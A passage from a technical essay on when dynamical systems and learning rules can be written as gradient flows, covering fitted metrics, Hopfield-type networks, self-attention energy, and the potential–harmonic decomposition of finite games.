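where E is the average over outcomes drawn from p. Statisticians and machine learning researchers call steepest ascent or descent in this metric the natural gradient. Harper shows with a short calculation that on strategy shares it is the Shahshahani metric, and *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) accordingly identifies the replicator equation with the natural gradient. For nearby distributions, the KL divergence is half the squared length, so distance reflects how easily data can tell two distributions apart. The divergence between frequencies of 1% and 2% is about 16 times that between 50% and 51%.

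*The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) states Chentsov's theorem that, for finite sets of outcomes, the Fisher (Shahshahani) metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that is invariant under sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that lose no information about the distribution. Suppose we label every member of a population red or blue by tossing a coin. This splits each strategy into two identical halves and adds no information. Shahshahani lengths stay the same, because 2(z/2)²/(x/2) = z²/x, while squared Euclidean lengths fall by half.

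The strength of this argument depends on which invariances we have reason to require. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) suggests that invariance under all sufficient statistics is too strong a requirement for some families of distributions. Surace and colleagues doubt that the Fisher metric's mathematical status carries over to biology, since it is unclear why natural selection would favor the metric.

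**Physical dissipation or noise.** In one of Mangesius and Delvenne's examples, identical capacitors discharge into one another through resistors. The potential is the stored electrical energy, and the resistances determine the metric. Under this metric, the squared length of a velocity is the rate at which the resistors turn energy into heat. An engineer could measure that rate without assuming that the circuit minimizes anything.

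The Shahshahani metric also has a physical source. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) connects it to the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the previous one. In a population of N, sampling gives the share xᵢ a variance of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/N and the shares xᵢ and xⱼ a covariance of −xᵢxⱼ/N. Apart from the factor 1/N, these variances and covariances form the inverse of the metric on the simplex, so a step that is long in this metric is one that sampling alone would rarely produce.

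Surace and colleagues suggest that the brain's metric could be based on metabolic cost or on Weber's law, under which changes of the same relative size count as equal. Neither is easy to confirm. In one model they discuss, a synapse adjusts its probability of releasing transmitter and the size of its response. The measurements, once normalized, are consistent with the Euclidean metric, but there are probably too few to rule out a metric based on metabolic cost.

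In a computer program, the update rule may determine the metric. If parameter i has a fixed learning rate ηᵢ, then G is diagonal with entries 1/ηᵢ. Exponential weights, a common learning rule for repeated decisions, gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its cumulative payoff. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities then changes at a rate equal to the difference in payoffs. This is the replicator equation, so the rule leads to the Shahshahani metric.

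This equivalence is exact only in continuous time. *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (2025) notes that the natural gradient gives the same direction in all parametrizations, but that finite steps end at different points depending on the parametrization. If the two actions that pay 0 and 1 start with equal probabilities, a step of size 1 along the replicator field raises the probability of the better action to 0.75. Exponential weights, which takes the same step in the log-probabilities, raises it to 0.731.

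## Finding a metric after the fact, and what it proves

Few vector fields are gradients in a metric fixed in advance. But if a function V falls along every trajectory, we can choose a metric afterwards that makes the field the steepest descent of V, except at the rest points. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) proves this for any continuous vector field with a continuously differentiable strict Lyapunov function V. For example, an inward spiral is steepest descent in a suitable metric everywhere but at its centre.

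### Building the metric

In any gradient flow, the velocity is perpendicular to the level sets of V, and V falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the velocity. The construction uses these two facts to define the new metric. Because V is falling, the motion never runs along a level set, so any small step from a state splits uniquely into a part along the motion and a part within the level set. The metric makes these parts perpendicular and sets the squared length of the velocity equal to the rate at which V falls. We can choose the lengths of steps within the level set freely.

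Take the spiral dx/dt = −x − 2y, dy/dt = 2x − y, with V = (x² + y²)/2. The level sets are circles. If u is the outward part of a small step and w its counterclockwise part, the construction gives the squared length

u² + c(w + 2u)²,

where c is any positive number. At distance r from the centre, the velocity has u = −r and w = 2r. The second term vanishes and leaves r², which is exactly the rate at which V falls.

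The constant c is one of many free choices in the metric. Matching the velocity to the gradient fixes only n of its n(n + 1)/2 entries at each state. For a network with a million weights, that leaves about 500 billion entries per state free, apart from the requirement that lengths be positive.

### The version for learning rules

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, apply the same idea to learning. Let L be the loss, g the update, and y = −∂L the direction of steepest descent in the ordinary metric. If the update lowers the loss, then y·g > 0. Define

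M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the n − 1 vectors uᵢ span the directions perpendicular to g. The first term turns g into y and the others turn it into zero, so Mg = y and the update is g = −M⁻¹∂L.

To be a metric, M must also be positive definite. For any vector x,

xᵀMx = (x·y)²/(y·g) + Σ (x·uᵢ)².

The terms in the sum are all zero only if x is a multiple of g. In that case the first term is positive for any nonzero x, because y·g > 0. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric with Mg = y has this form. They call the result natural gradient descent, using the term for any metric, not only the Fisher metric.

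How distorted M must be depends on the angle ψ between the update and steepest descent. A standard measure of distortion is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 1 when the metric treats all directions alike. Its smallest possible value is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

This is about 5.8 at 45°, 18 for the spiral above (where ψ is about 63°), and 131 at 80°. It grows without limit as ψ approaches 90°, where the loss stops falling. Shoji and colleagues suggest its reciprocal as a measure of how similar an update is to the gradient. The measure is valid, but it depends only on ψ, so it gives no more information than the angle does.

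One of their experiments uses feedback alignment, a training rule that replaces the backward weights of backpropagation with fixed random ones. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and computed an M that relates its updates to the true gradient. Such an M exists whenever the angle between the update and the negative gradient is below 90°, so finding one shows only that the updates pointed downhill.

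For finite steps, the result requires a small enough learning rate. A large step can start uphill and still lower the loss by jumping over a hill. In one dimension, M is a positive number and cannot reverse the gradient, so no metric describes that step.

### The centre of the spiral

For the spiral, the metric with the smallest condition number has c = 1/5. It gives a step (h, k) the squared length 1.8h² + 0.8hk + 0.2k² on the positive x-axis and 0.2h² − 0.8hk + 1.8k² on the positive y-axis. Neither formula depends on the distance from the centre, so the two stay different as the state moves inward, and the metric can't be extended continuously to the centre. The spiral's complex eigenvalues rule out any metric that is smooth there, and Bárta proves in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that even a continuous one is impossible, whichever twice-differentiable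 Lyapunov function is used.

The metric also hides the rotation. We can write the same spiral as −R∂V, where R is the constant matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1). This form is valid at the centre too, and the rotation is explicit in the antisymmetric part of R. A metric has to be symmetric, so it can reproduce the rotation only by varying with position, turning as the state moves around the centre.

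If the matrix doesn't have to be symmetric, almost any system can be written as a matrix times a gradient. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux use this form in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* to represent both systems with a Lyapunov function and systems with a constant of motion. For systems with a constant of motion, such as the frictionless pendulum, the matrix is antisymmetric.

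The gradient claim is more demanding when the metric must also cover the rest points. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, give exact conditions for a smooth metric when V has a single rest point, a minimum with nonzero curvature in every direction. V must decrease along the motion everywhere else, and the Jacobian of the dynamics at the minimum must be symmetric in the metric given by the second derivatives of V there.

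In a one-way cycle of jumps 1→2→3→1 at equal rates, for example, the KL divergence of the probabilities from their long-run distribution falls along every trajectory. A metric therefore exists that makes the dynamics a gradient flow of this divergence everywhere except at the rest point. Extending the metric to that point would require time-reversibility (detailed balance), which the cycle violates.

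### Losses that rise for a while

Training losses often rise temporarily. Shoji and colleagues therefore require only that the loss be lower after some fixed time m, so that L(t + m) < L(t). They then replace the loss with its average over the coming window,

L_avg(t) = (1/m) ∫ L(s) ds, from s = t to s = t + m.

This average changes at the rate [L(t + m) − L(t)]/m, which is negative, so the construction applies to it.

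The step is correct, but the process now descends a different function. Consider the loss x² + 10y², which rises at the rate 14 when the spiral passes through (1, 1). With m = π, the time of one full turn, the loss always ends up lower, because the state returns to the same direction but much closer to the centre. Averaged over that window, it becomes a multiple of

2.3x² + 1.8xy + 3.2y².

The original loss counts errors in y ten times as heavily as errors in x, while the averaged loss counts them only about 1.4 times as heavily. The averaged loss depends on the path the learner is about to take, so the objective now depends partly on the learning rule. If the spiral turned clockwise, for example, the middle term of the averaged loss would be −1.8xy. Averaging also makes the test very permissive, because with m = π this spiral passes for every loss that increases with distance from the centre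 in each direction.

Shoji and colleagues also allow the loss to depend on time, by adding t to the list of variables. Taken literally, this makes their construction apply to every process. If the loss is −t, it falls at rate 1 whatever the other variables do, so the construction gives a metric even for matching pennies, where the dynamics circle endlessly.

### Too many objectives

The theorem takes a function as given and does not determine which one to use. For dx/dt = −x, the functions x² and x⁴ both fall along every trajectory, as does any smooth function whose slope is negative to the left of zero and positive to the right. Surace and colleagues point out that x⁴ would need the metric 4x², which is zero at the rest point and so isn't a metric there. This excludes x⁴ only if the metric must cover the rest point, and even then many other functions remain.

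Nor is the ambiguity confined to contrived metrics. Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, study a model in which several input neurons compete to drive one output neuron. Let pᵢ be the probability that input i triggers the next output spike. For small learning rates, and with the noise averaged out, the rule is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − Σ pⱼ²).

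In the ordinary metric, this is steepest descent on −(1/3)Σpᵢ³ + (1/4)(Σpᵢ²)². It is also a replicator equation in which the payoff to i is pᵢ, so in the Shahshahani metric it is steepest descent on −(1/2)Σpᵢ². The two functions rank states differently. The first is lower at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) than at (0.5, 0.5, 0), −0.029 against −0.021, while the second is higher at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), −0.22 against −0.25. There are independent reasons to use each metric, so the motion alone doesn't determine which function the neuron minimizes.

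Even a process that ends in a cycle has a gradient form along most of its path. Let dr/dt = r(1 − r²) and dθ/dt = 1 in polar coordinates. The function (1 − r²)² decreases along the motion except at the origin and on the unit circle, so away from those states the motion is steepest descent in some metric. Yet every trajectory that starts away from them approaches the circle and goes around forever.

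Weaker definitions include still more processes. Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, argues that most machine learning is "scalar-reducible", meaning that some continuously differentiable function never increases as the system evolves. A constant function never increases, so every process meets this definition, including those Ran wants to exclude.

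### Is robust convergence enough?

One response is that optimization does not require a gradient. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent qualifies because it still reaches the answer if someone overwrites its estimate midway. A tree also qualifies because it regrows after losing a branch. A satellite does not, because a push puts it into a different orbit.

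Under this definition, the inward spiral counts as optimization just as straight descent does. The circles of matching pennies don't count, for the same reason the satellite doesn't. A stable cycle can count, with the cycle itself as the target. According to a critical review posted with Flint's essay, this is the standard notion of an attractor, and "despite perturbations" adds nothing, because any disturbance that leaves the system in the basin just gives it another starting point.

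The definition is enough for predicting where a process will end up, but an objective also has to rank the states that miss that target. Suppose a rail confines the spiral to the line x + y = 1 by cancelling the part of the motion perpendicular to the line. Ordinary gradient descent on x² + y² would stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the function is smallest on the line. The spiral stops at (−0.5, 1.5), where the function is five times as large. If the spiral starts from (1, 0), the function starts at 1 and ends at 2.5. The spiral lowers this function at every moment when it moves freely, but can raise it when the rail keeps the centre out of reach.

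The objection to a fitted metric is that it adds nothing to Flint's criterion. If a process converges stably to a point, the converse theorems supply a decreasing function, and a result of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová supplies the metric. Saying that the process follows a gradient in some metric then only restates that it converges stably. Surace and colleagues warn that gradient models lose predictive power when nothing restricts the metric. Shoji and colleagues take their result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning, but they assume that a loss falls and derive a way of writing the update. Their result lets researchers apply tools for gradient flows to other systems, but it adds almost no evidence about what a learner is optimizing beyond the observation that the loss fell.

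### Making the claim testable

The most direct remedy is to choose the metric before looking at the motion, so that the field can fail the symmetry test. Two defensible metrics can still give different objectives, as with the competing neurons, so the reason for choosing one has to rule out the alternatives.

Even if nothing fixes the metric completely, restricting its form allows predictions about new trajectories. Suppose someone claims that the spiral descends V = (x² + y²)/2 in a constant metric. The velocity is then −K∂V, where K is a constant symmetric matrix, the inverse of the metric. At (1, 0) the observed velocity is (−1, 2), so the off-diagonal entry of K must be −2. Because K is symmetric, x must rise at rate 2 at (0, 1). In fact it falls at rate 2, so the claim is wrong. If the metric could vary from state to state, the claim would not have failed here, but only because it would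 have predicted nothing about (0, 1). With noisy records, the same comparison becomes a statistical test.

Another check is to change the supposed objective and see how the process responds. The formula for M can't predict the response on its own, because it contains the update, which we don't know until we observe the response. To make a prediction, we must use the old metric with the new loss.

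Suppose we add a small term εx to V. If the spiral follows the gradient in the metric with c = 1/5, the velocity at (0, 1) should change by (−9ε, −2ε). If the rule instead multiplies the gradient by the fixed matrix R, the velocity there should change by (−ε, 2ε). Both rules give the same original motion and the same response at (1, 0), so only an experiment at another state can distinguish them.

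Changing the loss can also show that a process depends on it without following its gradient. If the minimum of V moves while the matrix R stays fixed, the rest point moves to the new minimum, but the motion still spirals. Flint describes a related property, retargetability, in which a tiny change, such as an edit to a robot's memory, gives the system a new target. A ball rolling into a valley lacks this property because redirecting it generally means reshaping the valley.

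## Networks with symmetric and asymmetric couplings

In a recurrent neural network, the units feed back into one another, so their activity keeps changing even while the weights stay fixed. For some of these networks, we can use the weights alone to construct a function of the activity and prove that it never increases as the network runs.

### Hopfield's energy

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, proposed a network that works as a memory: it starts from part of a stored pattern and settles into the whole. Each unit i has a state sᵢ, which we can write as +1 or −1. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. At random times, one unit adds up its input, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, and takes the sign of the result. If the input is zero, it keeps its state. The energy is

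E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j.

Suppose unit k flips, and let Δsₖ be the change in its state. If there is no self-coupling (wₖₖ = 0), the energy changes by

ΔE = −½ Δsₖ (Σⱼ wₖⱼsⱼ + Σⱼ wⱼₖsⱼ).

The first sum is the input hₖ, which caused the flip. The second contains the weights through which unit k affects the others, and these had no influence on the flip. If the weights are symmetric (wⱼₖ = wₖⱼ), the two sums are equal. Since Δsₖ has the same sign as hₖ, the energy then changes by −2|hₖ|. Every flip lowers the energy, and the network has a finite number of states, so the flipping must stop.

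A self-coupling adds −2wₖₖ to the change in energy when unit k flips. A positive self-coupling doesn't stop the network from settling, but a negative one can. For example, a single unit with a weight of −1 to itself flips at every update.

Hopfield's storage rule sets wᵢⱼ to the sum, over the stored patterns, of the product of the states of units i and j, so the couplings are symmetric. In simulations with 30 units and five patterns, about 85% of random starts ended at a stored pattern or its negative.

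The proof doesn't establish how long settling takes. In *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating*, Goles and Martinez (1989) construct symmetric networks of n units that need at least 2^(n/6) steps to settle when the units update in sequence. For 180 units, that is about a billion steps.

### Updating every unit at once

The proof also assumes that only one unit changes at a time. Two units with w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1 copy each other. If they start at (1, −1) and update together, they switch to (−1, 1), then back, and so on forever, even though each change alone would have lowered the energy.

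For simultaneous updates, the function that never rises involves two successive states:

L(t) = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ(t) sⱼ(t−1).

With symmetric weights, one more step changes it by

L(t+1) − L(t) = −Σᵢ [sᵢ(t+1) − sᵢ(t−1)] hᵢ(t).

Because sᵢ(t+1) has the sign of hᵢ(t), no term in this expression can be positive. If there are no ties, L stops falling only when every unit has the same state as it had two steps earlier. The network therefore ends in a rest state or a two-step cycle. *Beyond Fixed Points* (2026) also notes that symmetric networks with simultaneous updates cannot have longer cycles.

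### Continuous activity

Real neurons and amplifiers respond gradually. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, gives each unit an internal level uᵢ and an output vᵢ = g(uᵢ), where g is an increasing S-shaped curve. Without external inputs, and with the electrical constants set to 1, the equations are

duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

The energy gains a term for the response curve:

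E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ + Σᵢ ∫₀^(vᵢ) g⁻¹(v) dv.

If the weights are symmetric, ∂E/∂vᵢ = −duᵢ/dt. The energy then changes at the rate −Σ g′(uᵢ)(duᵢ/dt)², which is negative except at rest points. This holds for self-couplings of either sign.

Hopfield's network with symmetric couplings is a gradient flow, although his plot for two units shows paths that do not cross the energy contours at right angles. *Vector Fields and Neural Networks* (Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte, 1992) gives the metric for a more general class of networks. In Hopfield's case, the squared length of a small change in uᵢ is g′(uᵢ)(duᵢ)². This metric depends only on the response curve g and is also defined at the rest points.

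That more general class comes from Cohen and Grossberg (1983), who analyzed

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖdₖ(xₖ)].

Their form includes Hopfield's equations and the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species. The function

V = −Σᵢ ∫ bᵢ(z)dᵢ′(z) dz + ½ Σ cⱼₖdⱼ(xⱼ)dₖ(xₖ)

changes at the rate −Σ aᵢdᵢ′[bᵢ − Σₖ cᵢₖdₖ]². It never rises if the matrix of the cᵢₖ is symmetric, every aᵢ is positive and every dᵢ is nondecreasing. If an output curve has a flat stretch, such as a threshold below which a unit sends no signal, V can stay constant while that unit is still moving. Proving convergence then takes extra work.

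Both analyses also require fast feedback. Cohen and Grossberg point out that symmetric inhibition can sustain oscillations if it passes through slow intermediate cells. Each intermediate cell is in effect an extra unit that receives excitation from one unit and inhibits others, so the enlarged network is no longer symmetric.

### The smallest failure

Let w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1, with no self-couplings. Unit 1 copies unit 2, and unit 2 takes the opposite state to unit 1. Starting from (1, 1), the network goes through

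(1, 1) → (1, −1) → (−1, −1) → (−1, 1) → (1, 1).

In each state exactly one unit is due to flip, so the order of updates affects only the timing, and simultaneous updates give the same sequence. The network visits all four of its states and repeats, so no function of the state can decrease at every flip. Hopfield's formula gives E = 0 in all four states because the two weights cancel. The network is a game of matching pennies, with unit 1 as the player who wins when the coins match.

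In the continuous model, the same weights make the activity settle instead of cycling endlessly. The equations are du₁/dt = −u₁ + g(u₂) and du₂/dt = −u₂ − g(u₁). If g(0) = 0 and G is the integral of g from zero, then G(u₁) + G(u₂) changes at the rate −u₁g(u₁) − u₂g(u₂), which is negative away from the origin. The activity therefore spirals in to rest, however steep the response curve. The eigenvalues at the origin are complex, so the system is not a gradient flow in any smooth metric defined there.

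### Unequal weights that still have an energy

Unequal weights do not always prevent an energy. Suppose there are positive factors dᵢ such that

dᵢwᵢⱼ = dⱼwⱼᵢ

for every pair of units. The weights are then symmetrizable, and the energy is −½Σdᵢwᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ. A flip of unit k changes it by −2dₖ|hₖ|, so the original proof still works. The factors act as a rescaled metric.

We can test whether such factors exist without finding them. Shih and Weng (2000), in *Cycle-symmetric matrices and convergent neural networks*, use a theorem with two conditions. The weights wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ must have the same sign or both be zero, and the product of the weights around every loop of three or more units must be the same in both directions.

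Take three units that inhibit one another, with w₁₂ = −1, w₂₁ = −2, w₂₃ = −1 and w₃₂ = −2. Let the remaining pair be w₃₁ = −4 and w₁₃ = −1. The two loop products are

w₁₂w₂₃w₃₁ = (−1)(−1)(−4) = −4

w₁₃w₃₂w₂₁ = (−1)(−2)(−2) = −4.

The weights satisfy the condition, with factors d = (4, 2, 1). The energy is 4s₁s₂ + 2s₂s₃ + 4s₁s₃, which is lowest when unit 1 differs from the other two.

Changing the last pair to w₃₁ = −1 and w₁₃ = −2 makes the products −1 and −8, so the weights fail the condition. When a unit's two neighbors disagree, the neighbor with the weight of −2 determines the unit's state. Unit 1 therefore takes the opposite state to unit 3, unit 2 to unit 1, and unit 3 to unit 2. The three units cannot all do this at once, so the network has no rest state. When the units update one at a time, the network cycles through the six states in which the units are not all equal.

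The network follows the same cycle even when the asymmetry is tiny, for example if we replace each −2 with −1.01. Cohen and Grossberg describe a continuous counterpart with three competitors, in which almost all trajectories oscillate forever even when the coefficients are arbitrarily close to symmetric.

Hopfield, by contrast, expected approximate symmetry to be enough in practice. Both claims can be true because the outcome depends on how much energy each flip releases. In the three-unit cycle, the energy computed from the averaged weights is the same in all six states, so even a small asymmetry can drive the network around the loop. When inputs are large compared with the asymmetry, the second sum in the formula for ΔE cannot outweigh the first, and the energy still falls.

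### One-way connections

A feedforward network passes signals in only one direction, so it fails the symmetrizability test at every connection, where wᵢⱼ is nonzero but wⱼᵢ is zero. With fixed inputs it still settles, because each unit stops changing once the units before it have stopped.

A feedforward network has an energy, though not a quadratic one. If the n units are numbered in the order in which signals reach them, the energy is the sum of 2^(n−i) over every unit i whose state disagrees with its input. When unit k flips to match its input, the sum loses 2^(n−k). The flip can create new disagreements only in later units, whose terms add up to at most 2^(n−k) − 1, so the energy falls. *Discrete State Neural Networks and Energies* (1997) proves that a binary network updated in sequence has an energy if and only if no self-weight is negative and every loop satisfies a condition called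 quasi-symmetry. A network without loops meets this criterion automatically.

In *Convergent Activation Dynamics in Continuous Time Networks*, Hirsch (1989) studies continuous networks of the Cohen–Grossberg type in which symmetric groups of units feed forward into one another. He proves that the whole network has a strict Lyapunov function if the equations are smooth enough and no eigenvalue at a rest point has a zero real part. He warns that the convergence of each network in a chain does not by itself guarantee that the chain converges.

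Weak connections are another reason for settling. Suppose each unit's activity decays at rate cᵢ and no response curve is steeper than γ. Hirsch shows that every trajectory reaches the same rest point if

γ(wᵢᵢ + ½ Σ(|wᵢⱼ| + |wⱼᵢ|)) < cᵢ

for every unit, where the sum runs over the other units j. This condition doesn't mention symmetry at all.

### Large random networks

Hopfield also tried networks of 30 units whose weights were independent random numbers between −1 and 1. Most runs ended at a rest state, and 50 runs of the same network typically reached only two or three different end states. A few runs ended in a short cycle, and others wandered irregularly among states close to one another. Hopfield's explanation was that the second sum in ΔE acts like random noise with mean zero, so the energy behaves roughly as it would in a symmetric network at a nonzero temperature.

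Larger networks with simultaneous updates can have much longer cycles. Bastolla and Parisi (1998) describe two regimes in *Relaxation, closing probabilities and transition from oscillatory to chaotic attractors*. The average cycle has length 2 when the weights are close to symmetric, but its length grows exponentially with the number of units when a measure of symmetry is at or below 0.5. Such a network must eventually repeat because it has finitely many states, but in a large network this would take too long to observe.

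The classic result for continuous units is from Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988). In the limit of infinitely many units with independent random weights, activity dies out if the weights are weak and becomes chaotic once their strength passes a threshold. Trajectories that start almost together then separate exponentially fast.

Even so, part of the motion may still follow a landscape. Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte split the equations according to the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the weights. The symmetric part gives a gradient, and the antisymmetric part gives a frictionless, Hamiltonian motion if its matrix is invertible. One of their examples, reduced to two units, is

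dx/dt = x − x³ − cy

dy/dt = y − y³ + cx.

With c = 5, the activity settles into a loop of radius about 1.15 and goes around it once every 1.3 units of time, approximately. Doubling c halves the period but barely changes the radius. The antisymmetric weights set the speed of the oscillation, and the gradient part sets the size of the loop.

In 2013, Yan and colleagues split the dynamics of noisy networks differently. Their landscape is the negative logarithm of the long-run probability of each state, and the rest of the motion comes from a circulating flux, a probability current that persists in the steady state. For the inward spiral with equal noise in both variables, the landscape is a bowl and the flux is the rotation. For a network that oscillates, the landscape has a ring-shaped valley and the flux carries the activity around it. In that case, the landscape shows which states are common,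 but predicting the oscillation also requires the flux.

### Storing sequences

To recall a sequence, a network must keep changing state. Hopfield tried to achieve this by adding asymmetric weights that pushed the network from each stored pattern toward the next. The network could not follow sequences of more than four patterns, and it followed shorter ones unreliably.

Recent work shows that this limit came from the storage rule, not from asymmetric networks themselves. *Beyond Fixed Points* constructs networks with simultaneous updates in which both the number of stored cycles and their length grow faster than any power of the number of units. The cycles also tolerate heavy random noise. A simple example shows how a few units can produce long periods. In a one-way ring where each unit copies the one before it, a single active unit's signal returns after as many steps as there are units.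 Three such rings of 3, 5 and 7 units, running side by side, have only 15 units in total but return to their joint starting state every 105 steps.

*Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) builds the weights from the stored patterns and a small matrix A that describes how each pattern acts on the others. If the patterns are linearly independent, the weights are symmetric exactly when A is. For a network with 1,000 units and ten patterns, we therefore need to check only a 10 × 10 matrix for symmetry.

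### When attention descends an energy

Attention is the part of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) takes in information from the others. Each token is a vector xᵢ. Query and key matrices Q and K determine how much weight each token gives to the others, and a value matrix V determines what they contribute. If we treat the layers as continuous time and keep every vector at length 1, the model is

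dxᵢ/dt = the part of Σⱼ αᵢⱼVxⱼ perpendicular to xᵢ,

where αᵢⱼ = exp(βxᵢᵀPxⱼ)/Zᵢ, P = QᵀK, β is a positive constant, and Zᵢ makes the weights αᵢⱼ sum to 1.

Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, restates a theorem by Geshkovski and colleagues on when this is a gradient flow. It is sufficient that the matrices are the same at every layer, P is symmetric, and V = P. The tokens then climb

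H = (1/2β) Σ exp(βxᵢᵀPxⱼ),

so −H is an energy. Symmetry of P makes the derivative of H with respect to xᵢ equal to Σⱼ exp(βxᵢᵀPxⱼ)Pxⱼ, which is Zᵢ times the attention output when V = P. The metric multiplies squared lengths for token i by Zᵢ, which removes this factor. The weights αᵢⱼ and αⱼᵢ are usually unequal even here, but Zᵢαᵢⱼ = Zⱼαⱼᵢ, so Zᵢ has the same role as dᵢ in a symmetrizable network. Under these conditions every trajectory converges to a rest point.

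Other versions relax the conditions only slightly. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) allows P to have an antisymmetric part, with V equal to the symmetric part of P. But the tokens must start in a subspace that V maps into itself, and the antisymmetric part must contribute nothing to the score between any two vectors in that subspace, so P acts as a symmetric matrix there. For layers with several attention heads, *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) requires a symmetric P and a matching V in each head. Some of its results also require the product of different heads' matrices to be zero. Transformers do not generally satisfy V = P, but the paper proves that the energy still changes in one direction if the mismatch is small enough.

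*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) states that learned weights need not satisfy the symmetry condition, but that the symmetric part should determine the long-run behavior. Mireles James's results show a limit to this expectation. Consider three tokens on a circle, and let V have rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Its symmetric part is the identity matrix, which alone would make nearby tokens gather at one point and stop. With the antisymmetric part, they still gather, but the cluster then rotates forever with a period of 2π. During each turn, small differences between the tokens shrink to about 0.2% of their previous size. This holds for any P, including P = V.

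With other weights, there was strong numerical evidence of chaos with only three tokens. In a model with 60 tokens, Mireles James computed 40 Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink, and 26 of them were above 0.01. These results describe long-run behavior with fixed weights. An ordinary transformer has a limited number of layers with different weights, so its tokens may never have time to cycle, and an energy that decreases in one layer need not decrease in the next.

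"Gradient" can also have a looser meaning in this literature. *YuriiFormer* (2026) describes an attention layer as a gradient step on an interaction energy, modified by two learned transformations. Unless those transformations are restricted, the step is not guaranteed to lower the energy. For a particular layer, it is more informative to compute P and V from the trained weights and measure how far P is from symmetric and how far V is from P.

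## Splitting a finite game into potential and harmonic parts

A payoff table on its own has no Jacobian to test. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) instead splits any finite game into a part where one shared function accounts for every player's gain from switching strategies and a part that no such function can explain.

### A graph of gains

The graph of a finite game has a node for every pure strategy profile, which assigns one pure strategy to each player. An edge connects two nodes if they differ in only one player's choice, and its label is what that player gains by moving along it. The label changes sign if the player moves in the opposite direction.

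Matching pennies has four nodes: HH, HT, TT and TH. The first letter is the choice of the player who wants the coins to match. At HH, the second player gains 2 by switching to tails, because a loss of 1 becomes a win of 1. At HT, the first player gains 2 by switching to tails. At TT, the second player gains 2 by switching back to heads, and at TH the first player does the same. All four edges therefore carry 2 in the same direction around the square.

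In a potential game, some function φ of the profile changes along every edge by exactly the amount on the label. For other games, we choose the φ that comes closest, by minimizing the sum of squared differences between the labels and the changes in φ. This gives one linear equation for each node p:

Σ [φ(q) − φ(p)] = Σ gain(p → q),

where both sums run over the neighbors q of p. The changes in φ are the potential part of the labels, and the remainder is the harmonic part. The equations imply that the harmonic labels leaving any node sum to zero. In matching pennies, each node has one move that gains 2 and one that loses 2, so the right-hand side is zero everywhere, φ is constant, and the whole game is harmonic.

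A harmonic game rarely has a pure equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, and the gains from all deviations sum to zero, so each gain must be zero and every player would have to be indifferent among all their strategies. Candogan and colleagues also prove that a harmonic game always has an equilibrium in which every player chooses each of their strategies with equal probability.

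The harmonic part of a game can differ from its most obvious cycle. In one of their examples, three drivers each choose between two roads. The first driver loses 2 for every other driver on the same road. If the second and third drivers share a road, the second loses 1 and the third gains 1. The second driver therefore keeps switching away and the third keeps following, in a cycle of four steps. But the harmonic part is a cycle of six steps, in which all three drivers take turns switching and gain 2 each time. A cycle of profitable moves proves that a game has no exact potential, but we still have to solve for φ to find the harmonic part.

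### The nonstrategic part

If we add to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other players' choices, no label changes. Candogan and colleagues call this component of the payoffs the nonstrategic part. For each combination of the others' choices, it equals the player's average payoff over their own strategies. It doesn't affect which profiles are equilibria, but it can determine whether those equilibria are good for the players.

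In a prisoner's dilemma, the potential can rise while the players' total payoff falls. Suppose two players each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. These gains equal the changes in the function φ that is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when only one defects and 3 when both defect, so this is an exact potential game. As φ rises from 0 to 2 to 3, the total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2.

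The nonstrategic part here gives each player 4 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. Without it, mutual defection would give each player a payoff of 0.5 and mutual cooperation −1, so there would be no dilemma. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that, in any game, one can make the pure equilibria coincide with the Pareto optimal profiles, where no player can do better without another doing worse, by changing only the nonstrategic part.

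### The four-cycle test

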